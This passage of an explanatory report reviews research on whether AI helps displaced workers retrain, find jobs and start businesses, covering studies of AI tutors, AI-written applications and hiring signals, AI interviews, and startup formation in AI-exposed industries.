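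By contrast, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI helped students learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than those who were not on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 0.21 higher a week later. This is among the best evidence that AI can make learning faster, because both groups spent the same amount of time on average.

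These two experiments may have had different results because the participants had different goals. Shen and Tamkin told the developers to finish as fast as they could, whereas Contractor and Reyes told the students that their main task was to learn and paid them according to how well they did. A displaced worker taking a course is more like the students, while one learning on the job under a deadline is more like the developers.

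How people use AI also seems to matter. In both experiments, people who asked for explanations did better afterwards than those who had AI do the work. The developers' quiz scores averaged 24 to 39 percent for the three least successful ways of using AI and 65 to 86 percent for the three most successful. But participants chose how to use AI, and those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI help made later unaided work worse, mainly for those who asked for solutions instead of hints.

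### AI tutors over months and years

Retraining takes much longer than 35 minutes, so trials that last for months are a better guide. The longest, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), covers two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. It randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school. In those grades, students who were behind in maths spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Khanmigo asks guiding questions and gives hints but withholds answers. Students in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which included other practice software.

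Students in the chosen grades gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move an average student past two or three of every 100. The estimated gain for a full year of active participation was 0.14 standard deviations. Khan Academy achieves similar gains without an AI tutor, so its tutor, Khanmigo, may have added little.

One likely reason is that students hardly used Khanmigo. The median student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised, and only 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Adults who study alone may use such a tutor even less, because they lack the scheduled session and the teacher in the room that these students had. Khan Academy has since redesigned the website so that the tutor starts by itself.

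The trial better supports the claim that AI makes learning cheaper. The programme cost about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars and typically raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. A student who took part all year gained 0.14 standard deviations, nearly half as much, for less than 1 percent of the price, not counting the teacher, whom the school already paid. But most of that saving may come from the practice software, which was available before AI tutors.

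AI can also choose what a student should practise next. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same chatbot. Half, chosen at random, did exercises in a standard order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm picked the exercises, using each student's code and chatbot conversations to estimate how much they had learned.

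The 770 students in the final analysis took a written exam in person, without any devices. Those with personalised exercises scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, which by some estimates equals six to nine months of schooling. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The gain for beginners is encouraging for people who change occupation, but the result doesn't show how much the chatbot itself helped, because both groups had it.

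The study also doesn't show that students learned faster. Both groups completed about the same number of exercises, and Chung and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to greater engagement, including more time on the platform. A tutor that keeps people engaged could stop displaced workers from dropping out of a course, but it wouldn't necessarily help them finish sooner.

Beginners don't always gain the most from AI. The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in which 1,763 students either used a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini in maths lessons or had standard lessons. Those with the tutor scored 0.258 standard deviations higher, a larger gain than in Tennessee or Taipei, but the strongest students benefited most. If adults follow the same pattern, AI tutors will most help people who would have managed to learn a new occupation without them.

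### Adults who need a new occupation

Experience may also determine who learns from AI at work. The economist David Autor and his colleagues tested an AI drafting assistant with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. According to the newsletter The Signal, lawyers who had used the assistant then did 0.32 standard deviations better without it than those who hadn't. Most of that advantage came from senior lawyers, who gained 0.45. Among junior lawyers, AI led to more good results but also more poor ones. Autor and his colleagues suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise before they can gain lasting skills from AI help, and someone who has just changed occupation doesn't have one.

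A trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota had more encouraging results. One group used AI from the start of an assignment and the other used it only for a final edit, according to Midwest Frontier AI. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, who helped run the trial, says that students who used AI early did better later, even without it. But the participants were second- and third-year students, so they already had some legal training.

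No published trial appears to have given displaced workers an AI tutor and then recorded whether they found jobs in a new occupation. The claim that AI helps workers adapt fast enough depends on it helping them make that move. Most of the adults in existing trials were students or well-paid professionals with jobs, unlike the clerical workers whom Manning and Aguirre consider least able to adapt. A trial with displaced workers would be feasible, because evaluators of government training programmes already track participants' jobs and pay for years afterwards.

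Developers of teaching tools have also paid more attention to schools than to workers. Hardman's *From AI Tutors to AI Study Mates* discusses a May 2026 paper that profiles five AI learning tools as examples to follow. All five are in schools or universities, not workplace training.

### The parts of retraining that AI doesn't shorten

Workers often need a credential, as well as the skills, to get a job. According to *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy McKinsey, roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential or certification. The report estimates that about 11 million Americans may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade, and that only about one in seven of them could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining.

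Many occupations that look safest from AI require supervised practice with real people or equipment. In *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs*, Yoder (2026) reports that some people are leaving office jobs for teaching, health care and the trades.

Suppose a clerk takes a course with 600 hours of study and 600 hours of supervised practice. At 30 hours a week, it lasts 40 weeks. She needs $600 a week to live on, or $24,000 in all, and fees and a licence cost another $6,000. If an AI tutor halved her study time, she would finish in 30 weeks and save $6,000, a fifth of the total cost. None of the trials comes close to showing that AI can halve study time. She would save nothing if the college taught everyone at the same pace, or if she finished studying early but had to wait for a supervised placement, as she might when many people are retraining at once.

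She also has to guess which occupation will last. If the $30,000 course raises her pay by $7,500 a year, she needs four years to recover the cost. If there is a 15 percent chance each year that AI wipes out the raise, the chance that the raise lasts four years is about 52 percent.

Cheaper training makes this investment safer. If AI cut the cost of the course to $15,000, she would earn it back in only two years, and the chance of the extra pay lasting that long would be about 72 percent. But if AI also improved so quickly that the yearly risk of losing the extra pay doubled to 30 percent, that chance would fall to 49 percent.

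### Cheaper exams and certificates

People who think AI helps workers adapt can reply that it could also make credentials cheaper, by writing course materials and marking exams. Some evidence supports this. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people maths problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Learning did not differ significantly between the two groups given hints, but only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints.

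In the Taipei course, AI drafted the practice exercises and the tests that marked them automatically, and teaching assistants only checked and edited the drafts. Wiles and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to mark consultants' written answers after a data scientist had validated its marking. A college that saved staff time this way could lower its fees or test people more often.

AI also makes it easier to cheat, which raises the cost of a certificate that employers can trust. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* warns that most online courses assess students without supervision, so they can have AI do the work. These are the cheapest and most convenient courses for a displaced worker, but an employer may learn little from their certificates. Chung and colleagues banned devices and hired people to mark the papers for the Taipei exam, which led to a certificate that students could use in university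 applications.

Supervised exams can probably still identify people who have learned something. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete without an enforced limit on AI. Users who showed signs of replacing their own practice with AI tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among those who had reached major contests that ban AI. This suggests that the contests screen out people who use AI instead of practising. However, the contestants are elite programmers, and the study doesn't prove that the screening caused the difference.

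If a state let people take a licensing exam as soon as they felt ready, without requiring a set course, a clerk who learned quickly from AI could start work in a new occupation sooner. Retraining could also cost less, because an exam room and a proctor cost far less than a year's course. But this would require licensing reform, and nurses and electricians would still need supervised practice.

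## Whether AI makes it easier to find a job

Suppose 50 equally good applicants want the same bookkeeping job, so each has a 2 percent chance of getting it. If a chatbot makes one applicant's letter twice as persuasive, her chance rises to about 4 percent and everyone else's falls slightly. If all 50 use the chatbot, each is back at 2 percent, because the employer still hires one person.

AI tools help job seekers as a group only if they lead to more hires, faster hires or better matches. Most experiments compare people who got a tool with people who didn't, so they can't show whether the first group got jobs that the second would otherwise have gotten.

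### Advice on where to look

Some of the best results come from software that suggests occupations people haven't considered. In *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, Belot, Kircher and Muller (2026) ran a randomised trial with long-term unemployed people in Britain, using software that automatically added suggestions to their searches on a job site. People who got the suggestions looked at more occupations, found more jobs in the recommended occupations, and were more likely to find a stable job. The benefits were large, especially for those who had been out of work longest. An earlier draft reported significant effects among people who had searched at least once, so the tool may do little for those who have stopped looking.

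Advice like this could help a clerk whose occupation is shrinking, but it works less well if every other clerk gets it too. In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023) varied the share of job seekers in each region who saw vacancy information and suggested occupations on an online dashboard. Where fewer than half of job seekers saw the advice, it raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5 to 9.5 percent. When everyone gets it, more people compete for the same vacancies, which can undo the benefit. Altmann and colleagues call this a "cautionary tale" about scaling up personalised help.

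General coaching has done worse. In *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?*, Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues (2026) studied Bob Emploi, a French website that gave job seekers automated, personalised advice. They encouraged a randomly chosen 56 percent of the 212,277 people in their trial to use it, which raised use by 27 percentage points. Users felt better supported, but they didn't search for longer or in more occupations. Over 18 months the website had no effect on employment in any group, and the trial was large enough to measure this precisely.

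Bob Emploi predates today's chatbots, which can answer follow-up questions and help with a particular vacancy, so a better coach might still help people find work sooner. But the trial is a good reason to be wary of surveys in which people say a chatbot helped their job search, since they can feel helped without finding work any sooner.

Ben Dhia and colleagues suggest that coaching may need to come with specific job recommendations, but a second French trial, with 52,465 people, shows that even this may not be enough. In *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026) used statistical predictions to separate job seekers who were too pessimistic about their prospects from the rest. Among the rest, suggesting related occupations raised applications to advertised jobs by 11 percent but had no measurable effect on how many people found work.

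The researchers designed a different message for the pessimists, encouraging them to search harder and apply for better-paid jobs in occupations they were already considering. It raised the share who found work by 2.9 percentage points among pessimists who had been searching little. Pessimists who got the occupation suggestions mostly ignored them but still found work more often, though more of their jobs were temporary. An AI tool might therefore help someone more by identifying what is keeping them from finding work than by helping them send more applications.

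### Help with the application itself

Help with writing seems to get people hired in at least one setting. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, studied 480,948 people who joined an online job marketplace in the summer of 2021. A random half got software that flagged mistakes in their résumés and suggested clearer wording, and they were 8 percent more likely to find work on the site. Employers later rated their work 8.84 out of ten on average, nearly identical to the other group's rating, so the software doesn't seem to have led employers to hire worse workers. The researchers think clearer résumés helped employers see what applicants could do.

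If everyone's monthly chance of finding work rose by 8 percent, an average search of six months would become about two weeks shorter, a cut of 7 percent. That is somewhat short of the 11 percent cut that would offset the extra unemployment in Goldman Sachs's central scenario, and far below the two-thirds cut needed if displacement tripled. The gain also might not reach everyone. Van Inwegen and colleagues couldn't measure how many of the extra hires came at other applicants' expense, although they expected the number to be small.

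That software only corrected what people had written, whereas a chatbot can write the whole application. But this may not help applicants get interviews. In an experiment in the Netherlands in spring 2024, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (*Labor Market Signals*) asked 137 students to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. A random group could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies, who didn't know this, gave that group's letters higher marks but were no more likely to want to interview the writers.

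In an experiment with 137 students, ChatGPT mostly improved standard passages of their application letters, such as the introduction and conclusion. Recruiters cared more about the applicant's reasons for wanting the job, and ChatGPT didn't improve that part even though students repeatedly asked it to. It also cut grammatical mistakes by 39 percent but used longer words, so recruiters didn't find the letters any clearer. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the students used a free version of ChatGPT that is far behind today's models.

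In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues found that recruiters were no better than chance at telling which letters had been written with ChatGPT's help. When the researchers told them which ones had, recruiters favoured strong letters written without it. A good writer therefore benefits if employers know she wrote her own letter, but she has no easy way to prove it.

### Why a tailored letter used to count

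*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) explains what employers lose when anyone can produce a good cover letter. It studies about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where people hire freelancers for small tasks. Applicants name a price, usually between $30 and $250, and send a short written proposal.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal tailored to the job was a signal of ability, which worked like this:

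1. An applicant has to make an effort to read the job description closely and respond to its details.
2. More able workers find this effort easier, so they make more of it.
3. Employers can't see ability or effort, but they can see a tailored proposal, so they favour the person who sent it.
4. Less able workers could do the same, but for them the better chance of a job isn't worth the trouble.

Galdin and Silbert assume the second and fourth steps in their economic model, but their data are consistent with both. They had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely it responded to the job. When a worker spent more time on a proposal, it tended to score higher. Workers who had spent more time on their proposals were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Workers spent only about a minute and a half on a proposal on average, which made this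 effort very easy for AI to replace.

ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and Freelancer.com added its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Proposals written with the tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, those that took less time to write scored higher. A high score also stopped predicting that a job would earn a five-star rating.

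| Coding jobs on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Chance that an application succeeds (before = 100) | 100 | 45 |
| Share of jobs that led to a hire (before = 100) | 100 | 97 |
| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as a much better proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |

Galdin and Silbert observed the first three of these changes directly and estimated the price cuts from employers' actual choices. Employers hired almost as often as before, but freelancers had to send more than twice as many applications to win the same amount of work. This matches the example of the 50 bookkeepers. ChatGPT may not be the only cause, since the mix of jobs and workers on the site also changed.

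The study's best-known result comes from a simulation in which Galdin and Silbert fitted their model to the market before ChatGPT, then made written proposals useless as a signal and left everything else the same. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Without informative proposals, employers choose more on price, and the most able workers on the site tended to need higher pay. Average pay fell by 5 percent, and the share of jobs that led to a hire fell by 1.5 percent.

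The 19 percent fall in hiring of the most able workers is a simulated result, and nobody has observed it. The simulation assumes that employers give no weight to a better proposal, but in 2024 they still gave it some. AI has since become much better at writing, so they may now give it less.

### Employers turn to work histories

Employers on Freelancer.com relied less on cover letters soon after the site launched an AI writing tool. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications from the months around the launch. The link between a tailored letter and a callback, meaning a private conversation with the employer, weakened by 52 percent. For applicants who wrote their letters without the tool, it weakened by more than a third, so they also got less credit for tailoring them.

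Employers paid more attention to freelancers' past work and reviews instead. The link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew 22 percent stronger. This may be why Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled or what they paid. Workers with access to the tool seemed to get 5.2 percent more callbacks than they would have without it, but this result didn't hold up in further checks.

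That shift hurts people who have to change occupation. A bookkeeper with twenty years of good references has no record as a data analyst, and a cover letter was one of her few chances to explain why she could do the work. Freelancer.com shows employers an unusually detailed record of each worker's past jobs. Employers elsewhere have less detailed records, so they may find it harder to replace what they once learned from letters.

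The jobs site ZipRecruiter found that job seekers who use AI get more offers. The Freelancer.com data help explain why this doesn't show that AI caused the offers. Freelancer.com gave its writing tool only to members on its more expensive plans. In the sample that Cui and colleagues used for this comparison, before the tool existed, those members were already winning about 1.3 percent of the jobs they applied for, compared with 0.75 percent for other members. A survey after the launch would have found that people with AI got more work, even if the tool had done nothing.

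People who use AI in their job search may be more determined or better educated than those who don't, or work in occupations with more vacancies. Even if AI did cause the extra offers, some might otherwise have gone to applicants who didn't use it.

### More applications for each job

In July 2026 the average job advertised through Greenhouse, which makes hiring software, attracted about 254 applicants, according to Fortune (2026). Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, says a job seeker can pay about $20 for a tool that applies to jobs automatically. Axios (2026) cites figures from another recruiting firm, Ashby, showing that recruiters process about 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021. AI probably explains only part of the increase, because people also apply for more jobs when employers are hiring slowly.

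A job seeker who sends half as many applications while everyone else applies as much as before roughly halves her chance of an offer, and saves each employer she skips only a few seconds. Horton, Vasserman and Watt point out in *Reducing congestion in labor markets* that job seekers don't bear the full burden of their applications, so some jobs attract far too many.

The surge in applications doesn't seem to have slowed hiring overall, at least in one set of data. In figures from the recruiting software company Employ, reported by HR Dive, applications per job rose from 207 in 2024 to 258 in 2025, while the average time to fill a job fell from 68 days to 64. Rejection seems to come earlier instead. According to Recruiting Headlines' *About that Surge in Job Applications*, job seekers are half as likely to get a first interview as five years ago, but those who do are more likely to receive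 an offer.

Greenhouse's *The AI trust tipping point* describes how many recruiters now use AI to make the first cut because they can't read every application. In a survey that Axios cites, only 21 percent of recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people. A system may be especially likely to reject a displaced worker by mistake if it looks for experience in the occupation she is trying to enter. If many employers buy the same system, it could reject her at all of them.

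### Better screening and limited applications

Optimists can reply that AI will help employers find better ways to choose people. A recruiter would need 127 hours to interview 254 applicants for half an hour each, but an AI interviewer could speak to all of them on the same day. A clerk with an unusual work history would then at least get to explain it.

The best evidence on whether AI makes it easier to find a job comes from a trial by Jabarian and Henkel, in *Voice AI in Firms*. A recruitment firm received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. It randomly assigned eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed the interviews and made every hiring decision.

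Applicants assigned to an AI interview were 12 percent more likely to receive an offer than those assigned to a human interview, 18 percent more likely to start the job, and 17 percent more likely to be in it 30 days later, according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). The last two figures imply that people hired after an AI interview were about as likely to last a month as those hired after a human one. Professional recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would do worse.

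If the firm had more vacancies than suitable applicants, which is common in customer service, the extra hires probably helped job seekers as a group. If it had a fixed number of places, some of those hires took jobs that would otherwise have gone to people interviewed by a human. An AI interview may also reveal less about a bookkeeper than about a customer service agent, whose job is mostly talking to strangers. Axios reports that 38 percent of American candidates in a survey had stopped pursuing a job because the hiring process included an AI interview.

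Employers can also ask for proof that applicants can't produce with a chatbot. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live tests, or hiring someone for the first tenth of a project before offering the rest. A short trial could suit a displaced worker with no record in her new occupation, and she can accept one more easily than someone who would have to quit a job. But most permanent jobs can't be split up this way, and an employer can offer trials to only a few people.

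Another approach is to let people apply for as many jobs as they like but limit how many employers they can send a signal of special interest. Economists looking for university posts in the United States can signal at most two employers, and applicants for medical residencies have a similar system, as *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets* (2026) describes. The limit makes these signals more credible than cover letters, in which an applicant can tell every employer that it is their first choice.

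If each job seeker sent 40 applications a month and could mark one as a priority, an employer with 254 applicants would receive about six priority applications, few enough to read properly. The mark would show only interest, so the employer would still need to find out who can do the work. But the employer would no longer waste time on people who applied to everything. Applicants would lose little by having only one mark, because everyone else would have only one too.

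The scheme needs a platform or professional body that can enforce the limit across many employers. If each employer ran its own, applicants could mark every application as a priority. One alternative is to charge for the signal. *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that lets job seekers advertise themselves to employers. But a displaced worker with three weeks of savings may be just as keen as her competitors and less able to pay.

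Employers can also limit applications directly. In an experiment on an online job marketplace, Horton and colleagues capped the number of applicants per job, let employers lift the cap with a single click, and found that this could help. However, a cap favours people who apply first, which automatic tools are very good at doing.

AI could also suggest suitable people to employers directly, without going through applications. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) cites a 2017 study by Horton in which algorithmic recommendations of this kind substantially increased the share of vacancies that employers filled.

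## Whether AI makes starting a business a way out

A displaced worker who starts a business doesn't have to compete with hundreds of other applicants for a job, and if the business grows, she creates jobs for other people. AI can build her website, draft her contracts and answer her customers' emails, which she might once have had to pay someone to do. The evidence that AI helps people adapt is stronger here than for learning or job search, because several large studies have found that more firms start where AI is most useful.

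### How researchers compare industries

Most of these studies compare the growth in new firms between industries that are more and less exposed to AI. Suppose graphic design and plumbing each had 1,000 new firms a year before ChatGPT, and design then rose to 1,300 and plumbing to 1,100. Anything that affected both industries equally, such as cheaper loans, should have added about 100 firms to each. Researchers therefore credit AI with the other 200 firms in design, an increase of 20 percent.

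This comparison works only if design and plumbing would have grown at the same rate without AI. Researchers can check whether the two industries grew at the same rate before ChatGPT, but not whether something else began to favour design firms when ChatGPT was released. If AI also helped some plumbers start firms, the comparison doesn't count those firms as an effect of AI.

In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) applied the method to American industries from 2020 to 2024. They measured exposure by how often people used Anthropic's model Claude for the tasks in each industry's jobs, so the measure reflects actual use and not only what AI could do. The number of new firms grew over 20 percent more in industries with above-median exposure than in the rest. The increase was larger outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the main centres of venture capital, and in counties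 where few people already worked in the industry. This is encouraging for displaced workers who can't move.

Bena and colleagues also looked at what the new firms sell. Among startups founded in 2023 or later whose websites gave enough information, 42.8 percent sold products that depend on generative AI. This helps to rule out other explanations, such as low interest rates or remote work.

*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared small areas within the same city in China. It divided the country into cells of about five square kilometres and mapped more than 12 million newly registered firms. It counted a cell as exposed if someone there had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019, since people nearby would probably know more about using AI. After ChatGPT's release, exposed cells gained about five more new firms each quarter than other cells, which adds up to about 51,000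 firms a quarter, or 6.0 percent of all new firms in the country.

All of the increase came from firms with registered capital below 1 million yuan, and the number of new large firms fell. The share of founders who had started another firm in the previous three years also fell in exposed cells, so AI seems to have helped beginners. Cells with many patents unrelated to AI had no comparable rise in new firms. But a registered firm may not be doing any business. At a conference held by ABFER, an Asian finance research network, a discussant wondered whether the boom was "just a gold rush" and asked for evidence on survival and sales.

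*When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, reports that firm formation in the United States rose by over 10 percent more in industries where AI can help with the early work of starting a firm. New firms in those industries were also more likely to survive and grew faster. The dissertation attributes the increase in firm formation to cheaper experiments, such as testing a product before spending much on it, and finds no evidence that AI made up for skills that founders lacked. A displaced clerk would probably need help with missing skills as much as with the cost of experiments.

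### Why an application is not a business

The most up-to-date American figures count applications for an Employer Identification Number, a tax number that a business needs before it can pay staff. Partnerships and companies without staff also apply, as do many self-employed people who want a business bank account. A laid-off designer who applies and then accepts a job a few days later is still counted.

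Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, found that between October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and March 2026, business applications rose by 46 percent in professional services, which is highly exposed to AI, and by 7 percent in construction, which is not. But they also rose by only 7 percent in finance, the most exposed sector. Across 19 sectors, applications tended to grow more in sectors with greater exposure. This correlation was statistically significant every month from May 2024 and tended to strengthen, though Gallacher cannot rule out other causes.

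Applications from businesses that planned to pay wages fell over the same period. They fell less in exposed sectors, but Gallacher's estimates imply a drop of about 5 percent even for a sector as exposed as finance. Many of the new applicants may therefore intend to work alone.

Bena and colleagues also used the application data and found that applications grew only 3.8 percent more in exposed sectors, a much smaller effect than in their count of firms. The sectors in these data are so broad that they mix exposed and unexposed industries, which probably hides part of the effect. Still, with estimates ranging from 3.8 to over 20 percent, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

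Launching a product takes even less commitment than applying for a tax number. In *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, Kim, Kang and Song (2026) studied about 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new software and visitors vote on it. By 2025, launches by one person had grown nearly 90 percent more than launches by teams. But 97 percent of the solo products had no update within a year, so a launch is weak evidence that someone is making a living. AI is not the main reason for the lack of updates, because the figure was already 95.1 percent before ChatGPT.

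Teams' share of each day's ten highest-ranked products rose from 50 to 53 percent, even as their share of all launches fell. Kim and colleagues think the best products still need the varied knowledge of several people. But a displaced worker doesn't need a top-ranked product to earn a decent living; a bookkeeper could do so with fifteen local shops as clients.

Business applications in Gallacher's 19 sectors rose from about 419,000 a month to 478,000, or by about 700,000 a year. If AI displaced 1 percent of American workers each year, 1.45 million people would lose their jobs. The extra businesses would support about half of them if AI caused the entire rise in applications and every extra application gave one displaced worker a full living.

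A survey by the payroll software company Gusto suggests a much lower number. Of the 1,051 founders surveyed in *2026 New Business Formation* (Terrazas, 2026), 60 percent had used AI to start their business, and half said it made the process much faster or cheaper. Only 3 percent said they probably would not have started without it. Three percent of current yearly applications is about 170,000. This estimate rests on one company's survey and on founders' guesses about what they would have done without AI, and nobody knows how many of those founders had lost a job.

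### New jobs at some startups, lost jobs at others

New firms can also help displaced workers by hiring them. Bena and colleagues found that employment at firms less than two years old rose by 7.4 percent more in exposed industries, and average pay at those firms rose by about 5 percent more. Employment at older firms didn't change significantly. These government figures cover workers in nearly every industry, so they are better evidence of jobs than applications.

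But very young firms employ few people. If they employ 3 of every 100 workers in an industry, a 7.4 percent rise adds about one job for every 450 workers. Startups are also getting smaller. In a sample of mostly technology firms, Bena and colleagues found that startups in exposed categories had nearly 25 percent fewer employees at the end of their first year than they otherwise would have had.

In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied both the jobs that startups cut and the jobs that new ones create. They used employees' LinkedIn profiles to follow 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021. They worked out how much of the work each startup was doing just before ChatGPT's release could be done by AI, then compared startups in the same industry and state that had more or less of this work.

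Startups fully exposed to AI cut their staff by about 8 percent compared with startups that had no exposure. At median exposure, the cut was 3.1 percent, or about a third of a job at the average startup of 11 workers. The cuts began within two quarters and lasted to the end of the data in 2025. Fully exposed startups whose founders had a computer science degree cut about 19 percent, probably because these founders knew how to use AI.

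Larger employers have mostly responded to AI by hiring fewer young people, but at these startups hiring hardly changed and more people left. Most of those who left were junior staff or people who carried out work that others had planned. The table shows what happened to them, using the estimates for a fully exposed startup.

| Outcome | Extra people, for every 100 who would normally have left |
|---|---|
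| Left the startup | About 25 |
| Were out of work for at least six months | About 11 |
| Were out of work for at least a year | About 5 |
| Moved to a lower-paid job | About 21 |
| Started a firm | 1 or 2, statistically no different from zero |

The groups overlap, since someone can be out of work for seven months and then take a lower-paid job. The number who moved to better-paid jobs didn't change significantly. LinkedIn profiles don't show whether someone resigned or lost their job, and the pay figures are estimates based on details such as job title and employer. But people who leave by choice don't usually spend six months out of work and then accept less money, so Gupta and colleagues reasonably conclude that most of the extra departures were involuntary.

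Exposed startups became more likely to reach the top fifth for sales and to raise venture capital. The number of startups founded each quarter rose by about 6 percent in exposed markets, where a market is one industry in one state. Investors who specialised in these markets put about 12 percent less into each new startup but backed roughly 8 percent more of them.

The new startups' jobs roughly made up for those lost at older startups. Total startup employment in exposed markets fell by 0.5 percent, which is statistically no different from zero. This is fair evidence for the view that AI will create as many jobs as it removes, but it covers only startups. Gupta and colleagues also found that exposed firms with more than 1,000 employees and at least 25 years in business cut their staff by about 3 percent.

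Even if the total number of jobs didn't change, the people who lost jobs also may not have gotten the new ones. The share of managers and senior staff in exposed markets rose by half a percentage point, which suggests that many of the junior staff who lost jobs didn't get the new ones.

The new firms also hire for particular skills. In Bena and colleagues' sample, software developers' share of startup employees rose from 6.6 percent to 11.3 percent. Startups in exposed categories cut back most in occupations that make little use of AI. A displaced programmer may well find work at one of these firms, but an office clerk is less likely to.

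### Who starts the new firms

Bena and colleagues checked whether layoffs were pushing people to start firms. They found LinkedIn profiles for founders of about a third of the startups in their sample and looked at where those founders had worked before. After AI spread, founders in exposed industries became more likely to have worked for employers in the fastest-growing tenth, but no more likely to have worked for those in the fastest-shrinking tenth. Their earlier pay was no lower relative to other founders' pay, and they were no more likely to take a pay cut when they started their firms.

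This suggests that displaced workers aren't behind the increase, although some of the founders may have lost their jobs, since that happens at growing companies too. Gupta and colleagues' finding also suggests this, and the people in their study had an advantage because they already had experience inside a small firm.

In *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship*, Yan and Zhou (2026) used the careers of about 950,000 American LinkedIn users, up to early 2025, to study who becomes a founder. They found that AI exposure affected whether people started a first firm only among those who had worked as researchers, engineers or developers. Even in this group, the effect was close to zero for people with less than five years' experience. Everyone else was about as likely to start a first firm as before, however long they had worked.

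For technical workers in exposed industries, the increase is about half their usual rate of starting a first firm. But few people start firms in any year, so this amounts to about ten extra first-time founders a year for every 10,000 of these workers. If AI displaced 1 percent of them, 100 would need new work.

Yan and Zhou found a more hopeful result for people who used to run a business. Those without technical experience were starting firms again by mid-2023, sooner than those with it. A displaced office manager who once ran a shop may therefore have a better chance than one who has always been an employee.

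Two other findings fit the idea that starting a firm is a way out of unemployment. Marchesi and Tang, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, report early results in which people in occupations suited to AI moved into self-employment more often after ChatGPT's release. Firms in the more exposed industries didn't close more often. Bena and colleagues cite a study of the technology sector finding that AI may have pushed displaced people to start firms. But self-employment can rise because people have found something better than a job or because they couldn't find a job.

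### Starting from need

Economists distinguish people who start a business because they see an opportunity from people who start one because they can't find work. An engineer who leaves a secure job to sell a product she has already tested is in the first group, while a translator who loses her job to software and offers her services online is in the second. The engineer can wait until the plan looks good and go back to a job if it fails. The translator has to start at once, often in the same shrinking market, where hundreds of other displaced translators may be offering the same services.

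If a displaced translator does one short contract in a week, the government's household survey counts her as employed, even if she earns a tenth of her old wage. A boom in self-employment could therefore lower the unemployment rate while many displaced workers were badly off. Researchers would need to follow these workers' incomes to know whether they had adapted, and none of these studies reports what displaced workers earned after starting a business.

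Few founders give job loss as a reason for starting a business. In Gusto's survey, Generation X founders cited it most often, and only 10 percent of them did. The most common motive was building financial stability, at 51 percent, which founders could want whether or not they had lost a job.

Founders also need money, which AI does little to provide. Terrazas reports that 78 percent of new owners needed start-up funding and that they most often used their own savings. Suppose the translator needs $3,000 a month to live on, spends $4,000 setting up, and waits eight months for her first real income. She would need $28,000, or $24,000 if AI tools did all the setup for free. Many laid-off clerks don't have that much, and they can't raise it by selling a share of the business, as venture-backed founders do, because the business is mainly their own labor.

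### What happens when small businesses get AI advice

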